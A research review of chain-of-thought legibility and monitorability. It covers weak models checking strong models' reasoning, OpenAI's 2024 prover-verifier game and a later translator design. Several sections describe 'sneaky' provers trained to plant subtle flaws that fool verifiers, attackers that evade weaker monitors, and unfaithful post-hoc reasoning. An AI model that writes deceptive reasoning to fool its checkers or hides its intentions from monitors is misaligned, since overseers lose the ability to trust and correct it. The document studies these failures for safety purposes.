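# Testing whether chain-of-thought reasoning is legible by giving it to weaker readers

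## Why give a strong model's reasoning to a weaker reader

Many current large language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. For a mathematics problem, this may include calculations, false starts, changes of plan and checks, and it can run to thousands of words. The text a model writes before its final answer is the *trace*, and the model that wrote it is the trace's *author*.

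Several research groups have taken traces from strong models and handed them to a weaker *reader*, usually a much smaller language model and occasionally a person short of time. They want to learn how *legible* the trace is, meaning how well a stated reader can follow or check it. (The papers have their own names for the parties: the author may be a teacher, a provider or a prover, and the reader a student, a receiver, a monitor or a verifier.)

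Much of the interest comes from safety work. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that when people cannot easily supervise an AI system's decisions directly, it matters how the system reached them, and the reasoning trace is a promising place to find out. The trace is not much use for this purpose if nobody can follow it.

### What training rewards

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on hard problems the trace is part of the model's reasoning, not just commentary on it. Their argument is based on the design of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers for each piece of text it produces, and a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through text it has already written. A long enough series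 of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the trace.

So the text must contain some of the information used by the model that wrote it. Other readers may still not be able to understand that information, because a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because models first learn from a huge amount of human writing and tend to keep using words roughly as people do.

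The next stage of training gives less reassurance that the reasoning will be legible. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a very pure case, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. It sampled sixteen attempts at each question and scored each one for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Training then pushed the model towards or away from each attempt in proportion to the attempt's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The push applies to the whole attempt, and a muddled trace that ends in the right number gets the same reward as a clean derivation.

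DeepSeek deliberately left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. It then had to address readability separately. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one trace, so for the successor model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning and added a reward equal to the proportion of the trace's words in the target language. This reward is a weak measure of readability, because fluent nonsense written entirely in the target language would receive the maximum score.

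A reward for correct answers does not by itself put direct pressure on the trace to be readable, but other parts of training can still push it towards readable prose. Korbak and colleagues list some indirect routes. The same weights may produce both the trace and the final answer, so training that makes answers pleasant to read may also affect the trace, and human raters who see a trace may let it influence their judgement of the answer. DeepSeek applied direct pressure in R1's later training, when it scored helpfulness on the final summary alone but harmlessness on the whole response, including the trace.

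### Why the reader should be weak

If an AI system exceeds human ability in some field, the people who check its work are less capable than the system. Researchers can reproduce that gap by pairing a large model with a small one on problems whose answers they already know. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use small models as stand-ins for people, partly because researchers can set the size of the gap by choosing how much computing goes into each model. They add that developers already use models to help judge model outputs, which scales better than human judging, and that text a less capable checker can verify may be somewhat easier for people too.

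That last point still needs to be tested on people, because small models and people have different weaknesses. A person may lose patience with four thousand words of reasoning, while a small model may process all of them but make a common-sense mistake. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) concede in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that what is legible to a weak model could differ from what is legible to a person.

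Cost is another reason. A monitor that reads every trace from a busy system has to be cheap, so Roytburg and colleagues think weak monitors may become standard. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reasoning that Travels* that if weak models can work from a strong model's trace, there is less need to run the strong model for every answer, which would also save money.

The remaining reason is that a strong reader can overlook gaps when measuring legibility. If a trace jumps from an equation straight to its solution, a strong reader can supply the missing lines without noticing and rate the trace as complete. Roytburg and colleagues point out that a trace can be coherent from sentence to sentence and still skip reasoning that only a strong model can fill in. Measures that use a capable model as judge can miss these gaps. For example, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought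 Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) asked a strong model to grade traces on behalf of an imagined human user. They also tested their grader on traces from which they had deleted steps, which is a partial safeguard. A weak reader is more likely to fail when steps are missing, but its own weaknesses can cause the same kind of failure.

### Finishing, judging and tracing dependence

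In these experiments, "reading" can mean three quite different tasks. One is to finish the reasoning from the problem and the opening of the trace, and reach the answer. Roytburg and colleagues measure *transfer utility*, which is how well weak models reach the right answer as they receive growing portions of a strong model's trace. Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten segments and vary what the reader may do with the segments it has. In the *force-answer* condition, it must answer at once from the text, while in *free-generation* it may continue reasoning first.

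Another task is to judge whether a finished solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues train a small model to give each solution a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. They aim for *checkability*, which they split into completeness (the author produces correct solutions and the checker accepts them) and soundness (the checker rejects incorrect solutions, including those that a model of the same class wrote to fool it). Training an author to be checkable as well as correct can make it less accurate than training it for correctness alone, a loss called the *legibility tax*.

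Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which earlier step in a reasoning trace a later step depended on. To determine the right answer, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the later sentence again with sampling randomness switched off. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the old one, the later step depended on the deleted sentence. One could run the same test on the final answer. This kind of dependence is a fact about the model's behaviour, and the logic of the text may not reliably show it.

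One of their own test items shows how far apart the three tasks are. James runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres; how many metres does he run in a week? The trace, in paraphrase, begins like this:

1. James is doing sprints.
2. He runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, 60 metres each.
3. The goal is the total for the week.
4. Let me break this down step by step.
5. First, the components.
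6. He does 3 sprints per session and has 3 sessions a week.
7. Each sprint is 60 metres.

A reader can finish a solution correctly and still misjudge a completed one. A reader who takes over after line 7 and multiplies 3 by 3 by 60 gets the correct answer, 540. The same reader could then be given a completed version in which the next line adds the two threes instead, making 6 sprints and 360 metres. If it checks only that 6 times 60 is 360, it will accept the wrong solution.

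A reader could do the arithmetic perfectly and catch every error in it, yet still misidentify which earlier line made the model write line 7. When Levy and colleagues deleted lines one at a time, line 7 changed without line 4, which only announces a step-by-step approach. It did not change without line 2, even though line 2 contains the 60 metres and seems the obvious source. The problem itself also gives the figure of 60, which may be why the model didn't need line 2.

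### What a failure can mean

If a small model receives half of a trace and cannot finish, the trace may leave out steps. A trace has *coverage* if it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. It can lack coverage because the strong model did some of the reasoning internally and wrote down only the result.

The strong model's text may also be *post-hoc reasoning*, which justifies an answer but did not produce it. Emmons and colleagues see this as a danger on easy tasks, where a model can get the answer without writing anything down, and they restrict their measure to hard ones. A reader who follows post-hoc text carefully may reach a different answer from the strong model's, because the text does not lead to the strong model's answer.

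Legibility is a separate property from *faithfulness*, the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the author's answer. An unfaithful trace may still read very well. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes models that sometimes give superficially coherent arguments for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X. At least one of those arguments has to be wrong, but a reader might follow either without difficulty.

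The trace may also be good but beyond the reader's ability. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, give the example of a model that writes in French for a monitor that knows no French. The trace may contain everything the monitor needs, but the monitor can't use it. Missing knowledge causes the same problem. A trace on a graduate chemistry question may rely on a fact that the model that wrote it learned in training, and a reader who lacks that fact cannot recover it by reading more carefully.

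In practice, it is hard to separate a step missing from the reasoning from a reader's inability to follow it, since one reader can easily fill in a step that another cannot. For this reason, Emmons and colleagues define their coverage score relative to a reader. They ask whether a person with the same expertise as the user could reach the output without adding any non-trivial steps. The same trace may score higher or lower if the assumed expertise changes.

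### What a success can mean

Successes are no easier to interpret, because the reader may have copied the answer. The strong model can state its answer well before the end of a trace and spend the rest checking it, which leaves the reader no reasoning to do from that point on. *Answer leakage* is the explicit appearance of the final answer in the text given to the reader. Roytburg and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which the whole trace is the sentence "the answer is 5". Every reader would succeed with it without following any reasoning.

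Alternatively, the reader may have solved the problem unaided. To rule this out one needs a *no-trace baseline*, the reader's accuracy on the same problems without the trace. Authors and readers differ so much between experiments that raw gains over the baseline are hard to compare, and it helps to express them as a *recovered share*:

recovered share = (reader's accuracy with the trace − no-trace baseline) ÷ (author's accuracy − no-trace baseline)

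For example, if a reader scores 40% alone and 70% with traces from an author that scores 90%, it has recovered 30 of the 50 points between them, or 60%. This measure excludes what the reader could do alone, but it doesn't correct for leakage. A reader given only the author's answers, without the reasoning, would recover close to 100%.

A checker can also succeed without using the trace. If it can solve the problem, it can compute the answer itself and compare it with the one given. Kirchner and colleagues rule this out by assuming that their checker could not produce the solution without the author's help.

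Most experimenters want to find what Cheng and colleagues call scaffolding, where partial reasoning leads the reader to an answer it would not have reached alone. Cheng and colleagues compare force-answer with free-generation, which is one of several ways to distinguish scaffolding from copying and from the reader's own ability.

### One word, several definitions

Roytburg and colleagues rightly complain that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently. They define it as how easily smaller models engage with intermediate reasoning steps. Kirchner and colleagues call an explanation legible if a person or another trusted system can understand it fully enough to spot any error. They leave the question of how an explanation's author really reasoned to explainability, and they measure human legibility by how accurately people judge solutions under time pressure. They admit that there are other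 ways to measure it, such as testing whether a person can trace what a computer program does, find its bugs or summarise its purpose.

Emmons and colleagues rate how well a human can read and follow the trace on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating ignores correctness, so confused reasoning that pursues wrong approaches can still score 4. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, uses a cruder criterion, looking for nonsensical phrases, random words and stray non-English characters. Guan and colleagues mostly use a related concept, monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of the author's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Monitorability depends on the monitor's ability as much as on what the author wrote, and it does not require the trace to be faithful.

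The same text can be legible under one of these definitions and illegible under another. A trace in clear English with a subtle false step in the middle can earn full marks for legibility on the scale of Emmons and colleagues and would satisfy Jose's criteria, but for Kirchner and colleagues its legibility depends on whether the checker catches the false step. A sound derivation in French, written in reply to an English question, scores 0 for legibility on the scale of Emmons and colleagues but can still score 4 for coverage, and a small model that knows French might finish it without trouble.

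## Training a strong model for a weak checker: the 2024 OpenAI experiment

In July 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment that measured what a strong model loses when it has to write for a weak checker. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. This was about six months before DeepSeek published R1, and the model that wrote the solutions was not a reasoning model in today's sense. It had light training on human-written derivations, and it wrote a single worked solution followed by an answer. That worked solution is both the trace and the explanation that readers have to check.

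The paper calls the model that writes solutions the *prover* and the small model that judges them the *verifier*. The terms come from the *prover-verifier game* that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which one player argues for an answer, the other decides whether to accept it, and both improve by training against each other.

### Training for correct answers alone

Before adding a verifier, the team used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions got longer as the model began solving each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. At about 8,000 training steps, accuracy fell sharply because solutions were reaching the maximum length.

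To find out how much this mattered to a reader, the researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and were told in their instructions that they might not have time to read everything. The researchers assigned solutions to 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgements. They excluded four contractors whose accuracy they could not distinguish from guessing. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

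The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were less accurate and slower with solutions from the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on those solutions. Accuracy fell most on questions that this model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

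Some of this loss may come from length alone. If a solution works the same problem three times, a contractor with 45 seconds may never reach the faulty step, even if every sentence is clear. The measure cannot separate long text from confused text. The contractors had to judge the whole solution, but the paper counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right. A contractor who noticed a bad step and rejected a solution with a right answer would presumably have been marked wrong.

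### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues state the two halves of checkability formally. Let π(*x*) be the author's solution to a problem *x*, and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) the verifier's score for it, from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). The conditions are:

- *Completeness:* for every problem *x*, the solution π(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
- *Soundness:* for every problem *x* and every author π′ in the same model family, if π′(*x*) is incorrect, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

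A verifier can satisfy completeness alone by accepting everything, as long as the author is always right, or soundness alone by rejecting everything. Meeting both conditions is hard because the verifier must tell good solutions from bad ones that another model wrote specifically to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues limit these adversaries to the author's own model family because they want to know whether one can trust a system of a given size, design and training method. A verifier could therefore meet both conditions even if a much stronger system could fool it.

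Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness mixes checkability with correctness. A model could get some problems wrong and still give perfectly checkable solutions to the others. They prefer a conditional version, in which the verifier must accept the model's solution whenever it is correct. The objection seems right, and it matters for the legibility tax because the original definition requires one model to both solve problems correctly and write checkable solutions.

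Kirchner and colleagues also connect the two conditions to a game. The author plays one of two roles, *helpful* (write a correct solution) or *sneaky* (write an incorrect one that passes), and the verifier commits to its scoring before the author responds. The verifier is judged on an equal mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions and loses whenever its score departs from the truth. The author always earns more for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it earns more for a higher score. They prove that this game has an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

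In equilibrium the verifier is sound, meaning that no wrong solution scores above 0. The verifier makes no errors on the solutions the author actually writes, so the sneaky author's wrong solutions score 0. If any other wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky author could get a higher reward by writing it instead, and the players would not be in equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the author can write any possible solution, which no trained network can do. Training may also fail to find the equilibrium. The theorem gives a reason to set up the game this way, but the experiment has to show whether it works. The researchers settled for approximations, with an author that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the author's correct solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones under a limited set of attacks.

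### A round of training

The team enlarged its set of problems with 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated, then split the whole set in half, so that author and verifier never trained on the same problem. Both models go back to their starting weights at the beginning of every round. Only the verifier's training data changes from one round to the next. A round goes like this:

1. The starting author and the authors from earlier rounds supply solutions to the verifier's half of the problems. The researchers balance these so that half are correct.
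2. The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. It gives each an unrestricted score *V* in place of the 0-to-1 number, and training raises σ(*V*correct − *V*incorrect), where σ is the logistic function. With scores of 2 and 0 this comes to about 0.88, and with equal scores it is 0.5. A small penalty on large scores keeps them centred on zero.
3. The author trains by reinforcement learning on the other half of the problems. For each attempt it receives the helpful or the sneaky role at random. Both roles use the same weights and differ only in the prompt. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and forbids the author to point it out.
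4. In the main run, the round stops when the sneaky role's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Because of the last step, a trick that works in one round should stop working in the next, so the model in the sneaky role has to find another. In OpenAI's example, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. The sneaky solution in round 1 correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then claims that 5 times 9 is 36. The one in round 3 multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75, with no arithmetic errors. A verifier that had learned only to check arithmetic would reject the first solution but accept the second.

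To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of sneaky solutions. The worst portion of each solution stayed very poor across rounds, but the average portion improved, which fits with a single flaw in otherwise sound text.

### The reward, worked through

The reward that worked best for legibility is *signed relative convincingness*. It compares solutions to the same problem, written in the same role. For example, if the verifier scores four solutions 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

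A solution above the average receives its normalised score if it fits the role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't. Any solution at or below the average receives −1, whatever its answer.

| Verifier's score | Normalised score | Reward if it fits the role | Reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

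If the role is helpful, and the solutions scoring 2 and 0 are correct while the other two are wrong, the four rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The correct solution that scored 0 does worse than the wrong solution that scored 1. Even if all four were correct, two of them would still earn −1.

This breaks the theorem's requirement that a solution which fits the role should always receive a higher reward than one which doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritized convincing the verifier over fitting the role because training converged better that way. They also tried a reward that followed the requirement more closely, which gave any solution that fit the role the verifier's score and any other solution a flat −2. With this reward, the number of steps the sneaky role needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently from round to round.

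They think style caused the problem. If helpful and sneaky solutions soon look different, a verifier can score well by recognising the style, without learning anything about correctness. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Under the signed relative reward, this model could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but performed at about chance in the last round. Under the alternative reward, it could tell them apart throughout.

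The −1 reward for below-average solutions may help cause the legibility tax. On a hard problem, the strong model may find only an awkward way to reach the right answer, which this reward would discourage it from using. This is an inference from the formula, and no experiment in the paper isolates the effect.

Other factors may also have lowered accuracy. The helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and the researchers suspect this happened because it shared weights with the sneaky role. The model also had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so a rule about explanations limited its thinking. The researchers therefore think the trade-off they measured may be too pessimistic, and they suggest leaving the explanation to a separate translator model.

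### What checkability cost

After the last round, the helpful author had made half of the improvement over the starting model that training for correctness alone would have brought, according to OpenAI. Kim and Lee read the results as 60% accuracy for the helpful author and 80% for the correctness-only model, which makes the tax 20 percentage points. If both descriptions hold, the starting model's accuracy was about 40%. All of these figures are rough because the original results appear as plotted curves.

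The idea of a tax comes from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022). An alignment tax is any loss of performance, extra development effort or delay in deployment that comes from aligning an AI system. Leike, who also co-wrote the paper on the 2024 experiment, worries that companies in a competitive market can't accept a large tax. The legibility tax is a loss of performance, and 20 points on grade-school maths would be a large one.

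The size of the legibility tax depends on where each training run stopped. If Kirchner and colleagues had used an earlier correctness-only model, which was less accurate but easier to read, the tax would have been smaller. They knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. A fairer comparison would match the two models on how well people judge their solutions and then compare accuracy.

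### Whether the solutions became easier to check

The contractors judged the helpful author's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end they did about as well as they had with the starting model's solutions, even though the helpful author had become much better at mathematics. No person had rated its writing during training, and the only pressure towards clear text came from a small model. The result surprised the researchers and is the best in the paper, but it leaves open how far small models can stand in for people in general.

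The incorrect solutions in this part of the study were accidental errors. The researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from the model in its helpful role, and dropped problems that lacked either kind. The contractors therefore saw only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This doesn't test soundness, which concerns deliberate deception and was tested with people only in an earlier pilot.

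In the pilot, ten contractors had a minute per solution, and their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have lowered their accuracy on later rounds, or learning could have raised it, even if the solutions were no harder. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and call the pilot potentially flawed, but they report the fall in their abstract without that warning. The pilot can't establish that the fall is real, though it may well be, since later sneaky solutions do contain subtler errors.

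The evidence is better for the small verifiers. The sneaky role shares weights with the helpful one during training, which may hold it back, so the researchers also trained separate attackers only to fool the verifier. Some attackers used the reward from training, some used the alternative reward, and some maximised the verifier's score. Attackers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack fooled verifiers with a hundredth of the author model's computing power, at least within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

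Another test controlled for the improving accuracy of the model that wrote the solutions. The researchers took equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem and checked whether the one the verifier rated highest was correct. Later verifiers chose correctly more often. Neither test proves soundness, because there is no simple way to try every possible attacker. The attacks come closer to measuring how hard the verifier was to fool, which increased over training.

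### How weak the verifier should be

The researchers measured the gap between author and verifier by how much computation went into each model's initial training. In the experiment described so far, the verifier's initial training used a thousandth as much computation as the author's. The training dynamics were much the same with larger verifiers, up to about a sixtieth of the author's computation.

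With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the models trained to write solutions were weak and their solutions hard to read. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens by repeatedly announcing that it will define some useful concepts and notations, and concludes that he paid 385 dollars. The verifier was apparently too weak to penalise this.

A verifier equal to the author failed differently. It did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the resulting author was accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that when the two models are very similar, the author in its sneaky role can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes and exploit them. They also suspect that the weakest verifiers may have too little ability to verify at all.

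These explanations are guesses, and so is the claim that size was the cause. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data only for a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, and used the same mixture at the other sizes. They say they can't rule out poor settings as the reason for the failures at the extremes. If size is what matters, the method must stop working somewhere between a sixtieth of the prover's size and equal size, which is a wide range.

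### Answer keys and easy problems

The training needs a known answer to every problem, because the verifier learns from solutions already marked correct or incorrect, and the reward for the model that writes the solutions depends on the same marks. But a weak checker would be most valuable on problems whose answers nobody knows. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers would keep doing so when the answers are unknown. They did not test this, and they had only one set of problems to train on.

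That set is also easy, and its solutions follow a fairly standard pattern. A grade-school problem breaks down into a few steps, each of which a reader can check in seconds. Harder mathematics may need an idea that is difficult to verify however long the explanation, and people can give almost no reasons for some judgements. The researchers give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain.

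Two other concerns turned out to matter less. The maths problems generated by ChatGPT may include wrong answers, but verifiers trained on them did about as well as verifiers trained on the original problems. The model that wrote the solutions had also seen some of the training problems before the experiment, but the training dynamics were similar when it started from a model without the extra maths training.

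### Later tests on other models

Kim and Lee repeated the original game in 2026 with models that anyone can download, Llama-2-7b-chat as the author and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. On a set of grade-school problems, the author solved 9.6% before training, 57.0% after training for correctness alone, and 22.3% after training in the game. Training in the game therefore left accuracy about 35 points lower than training for correctness alone. It produced just over a quarter of the improvement, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment.

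This is better evidence that the tax exists than of how large it is. Kim and Lee changed the learning algorithm, the verifier's loss function, the prompts and the scaling of the reward, and they gave the sneaky role the correct answer so that it didn't have to work out what to avoid. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the author, which looks like a much narrower gap than in OpenAI's experiment (though parameters and computing power are different measures). They did not test people, and their author was not a reasoning model either.

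Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, revisited the experiment's other claim, that training for correct answers makes text harder to follow. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate written solutions. Three other small models then received growing portions of each trace, without the question, and had to guess the answer given by the model that wrote it.

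For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reward training were harder to follow, even when the researchers compared versions of similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had to find new ways to solve the problems, and their language changed as they did so. The evidence from three small models is only suggestive, but if this explanation is right, illegibility appears mainly when a model is learning something new.

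Sullivan and Koller also offer a proof that a tax is unavoidable. They define drift as the statistical distance between how the model writes a trace and answer and how people would. They show that loosening any limit on drift raises the maximum possible reward. They connect this with DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language, which made traces more readable but lowered performance somewhat.

The proof does not show that traces become harder to read. The best possible model puts all its probability on the likeliest answer, whereas people are assumed always to leave some on others, so a model can drift simply by becoming surer of its answers. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the wording of the trace need not change at all. This may still count as drift, as they argue, because the same words would now lead to different answers. The theorem also does not determine how large the loss is,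 and they have not yet tested it in an experiment.

Other researchers had a strong model share the writing with a weaker one during training (*Tandem Training for Language Models*, 2025), so the strong model did well only if its partner could continue from what it wrote. The experiments used simple success-or-failure rewards, and both models had to split text into the same tokens.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on reasoning models. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus write the traces, which are cut at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of their length. Three readers continue from each cut: Qwen3-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning. One reader is therefore always the same type of model as the writer. The writer gets a point whenever a reader reaches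 the writer's own answer, right or wrong. Sivakumaran and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it rewards text that other models can continue to the same answer. The readers are also about as large as the writers, so the experiment doesn't test weak readers.

Training for these matches alone lowered average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks by 3.2 points for Qwen3 and 2.2 for Phi-4, compared with the untrained models. Training with a combined reward for matches and correct answers is a closer parallel to the legibility tax. It left both models' average accuracy on the same benchmarks about 4 points below that of versions trained for correctness alone. Part of that gap may come from the weighting, since the combined reward gives 3 points for a correct answer and 9 for full agreement among the readers.

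Correctness-only training again produced the least legible traces, this time as rated by a language model using the scale of Emmons and colleagues. The decline was small, about 2 points from 93 out of 100, whereas the 2024 solutions had become unintelligible. Sivakumaran and colleagues got the best compromise by training for the two goals separately. They first rewarded matches, then trained the model on correct answers with a method that computes its loss only on the answer, so the trace gets no direct training signal. This reduced the gap to correctness-only training to about 1 point for Qwen3 and 1.5 for Phi-4.

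## Using a separate translator to avoid the accuracy loss

Kirchner and colleagues suggested a separate translator model partly to avoid the accuracy loss and partly because they worried that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks might teach it to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built a system of this kind in February 2026. They train a *solver* only to produce correct answers, then freeze its weights. A second model, the *translator*, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for a small verifier. The system keeps almost all of the solver's accuracy, but whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check is much less certain.

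### Taking correctness out of the definition

Under Kim and Lee's conditional version of completeness, the verifier must accept the translator's solution whenever it is correct, but the solver may be wrong. They also widen soundness: the verifier must reject every possible incorrect solution, not just those from authors in the same model family.

The translator has to end with the same answer as the solver, whether or not that answer is correct. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but "answer agreement" is more exact because the requirement concerns only the final answer, not how the solver reached it.

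Requiring the translator to keep the solver's answer causes a problem when that answer is wrong, because a sound verifier must reject it. As in the 2024 game, the translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for an incorrect answer. When the solver is wrong, the translator argues for an incorrect answer in both roles, so a reward for convincing the verifier would train it to deceive the verifier in both.

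### How the reward treats wrong answers

Kim and Lee adapted their reward from the 2024 one. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the verifier scores them. Subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each version a normalised score. In the non-sneaky role, a version receives −2 if it changes the solver's answer or scores average or below. Any other version receives its normalised score if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

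If the raw scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, for example, the rewards for versions that keep the answer are:

| Normalised score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The change of sign penalises a very convincing case for a wrong answer more than a mildly convincing one. However, the formula as printed gives the heaviest penalty, a flat −2, to the least convincing versions, which are the ones a user would want when the answer is wrong. With only four versions, a normalised score can't exceed about 1.73, so an above-average version always loses less than 2. The formula therefore weakens the incentive to be convincing on wrong answers but does not reverse it.

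This reward depends on whether the solver was right, so training still needs an answer key. But in its ordinary role, the translator has no access to the key. To write less convincingly only when the answer is wrong, it would have to detect the solver's mistakes itself, which a 7-billion-parameter model may often fail to do.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and Lee prove a counterpart to the 2024 theorem. The verifier again commits to its scoring first and the translator responds. The game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and both completeness and soundness hold.

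The reward in the theorem is simpler than the one used in training. Under the theorem's reward, keeping the solver's answer always earns more than changing it, and among versions that keep it, a higher score always earns more, even if the answer is wrong. This does no harm in equilibrium, because a sound verifier gives every wrong solution 0, so the translator gains nothing by arguing better. A real verifier makes mistakes that a translator can exploit. That is a good reason for the change of sign in training, but the theorem does not cover the training reward.

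The proof also assumes that the translator can produce any text and that there is a perfect verifier, which classifies every solution correctly. Such a verifier could have all the answers stored and ignore the reasoning. A translator that wrote only the solver's final answer would then meet every condition in the theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee an explanation that a weak reader could use. The translator needs to explain the reasoning only if the verifier cannot solve the problems alone, and the theorem does not include that limit.

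### Is the tax gone?

Kim and Lee used the same models as in their repeat of the original game, with Llama-2-7b-chat, released in 2023, as the starting point for both solver and translator. They took 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of grade-school maths problems, sampled 16 solver solutions to each and ran eight rounds of the game. The table compares the translator's accuracy on 1,024 test problems with the results from that repeat:

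| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, so it differed on about two problems. The difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is one problem.

The design almost guarantees that the legibility tax will disappear by this measure, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Any translator that obeyed would keep the solver's accuracy, even if everything before the last line were nonsense. The accuracy figures show that the translator can copy an answer reliably. To show that the tax has gone, Kim and Lee would also need to show that the translations are at least as easy to check as the solutions from the ordinary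 game.

Their evidence on this is thin. They acknowledge that they did not test people, and they do not report how often the verifier accepted correct translations or rejected incorrect ones. They observe that translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. The sneaky role also needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier became harder to fool. With an even smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, they saw only limited improvement in legibility.

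One of their samples gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today; how many did it lend in total? The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, then adds 42 to get 168. The untrained translator's version is wordy but includes both steps. After eight rounds, the translator states yesterday's figure as 42 and works out today's as 126, then gives the answer as 168 without doing the addition. The sneaky version from the same round also states 42 and works out 126, but gives 126 as the answer.

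The correct and incorrect solutions therefore differ only in the last number. To tell them apart, a verifier has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition itself. The missing step is trivial for most people, so the translation might still get a full coverage score on Emmons and colleagues' measure, which penalises only non-trivial gaps. But the translator was instructed to explain every step, and training seems to have removed the one that mattered most for checking. This is only one example, and Kim and Lee present the translation as an improvement because it is short and direct.

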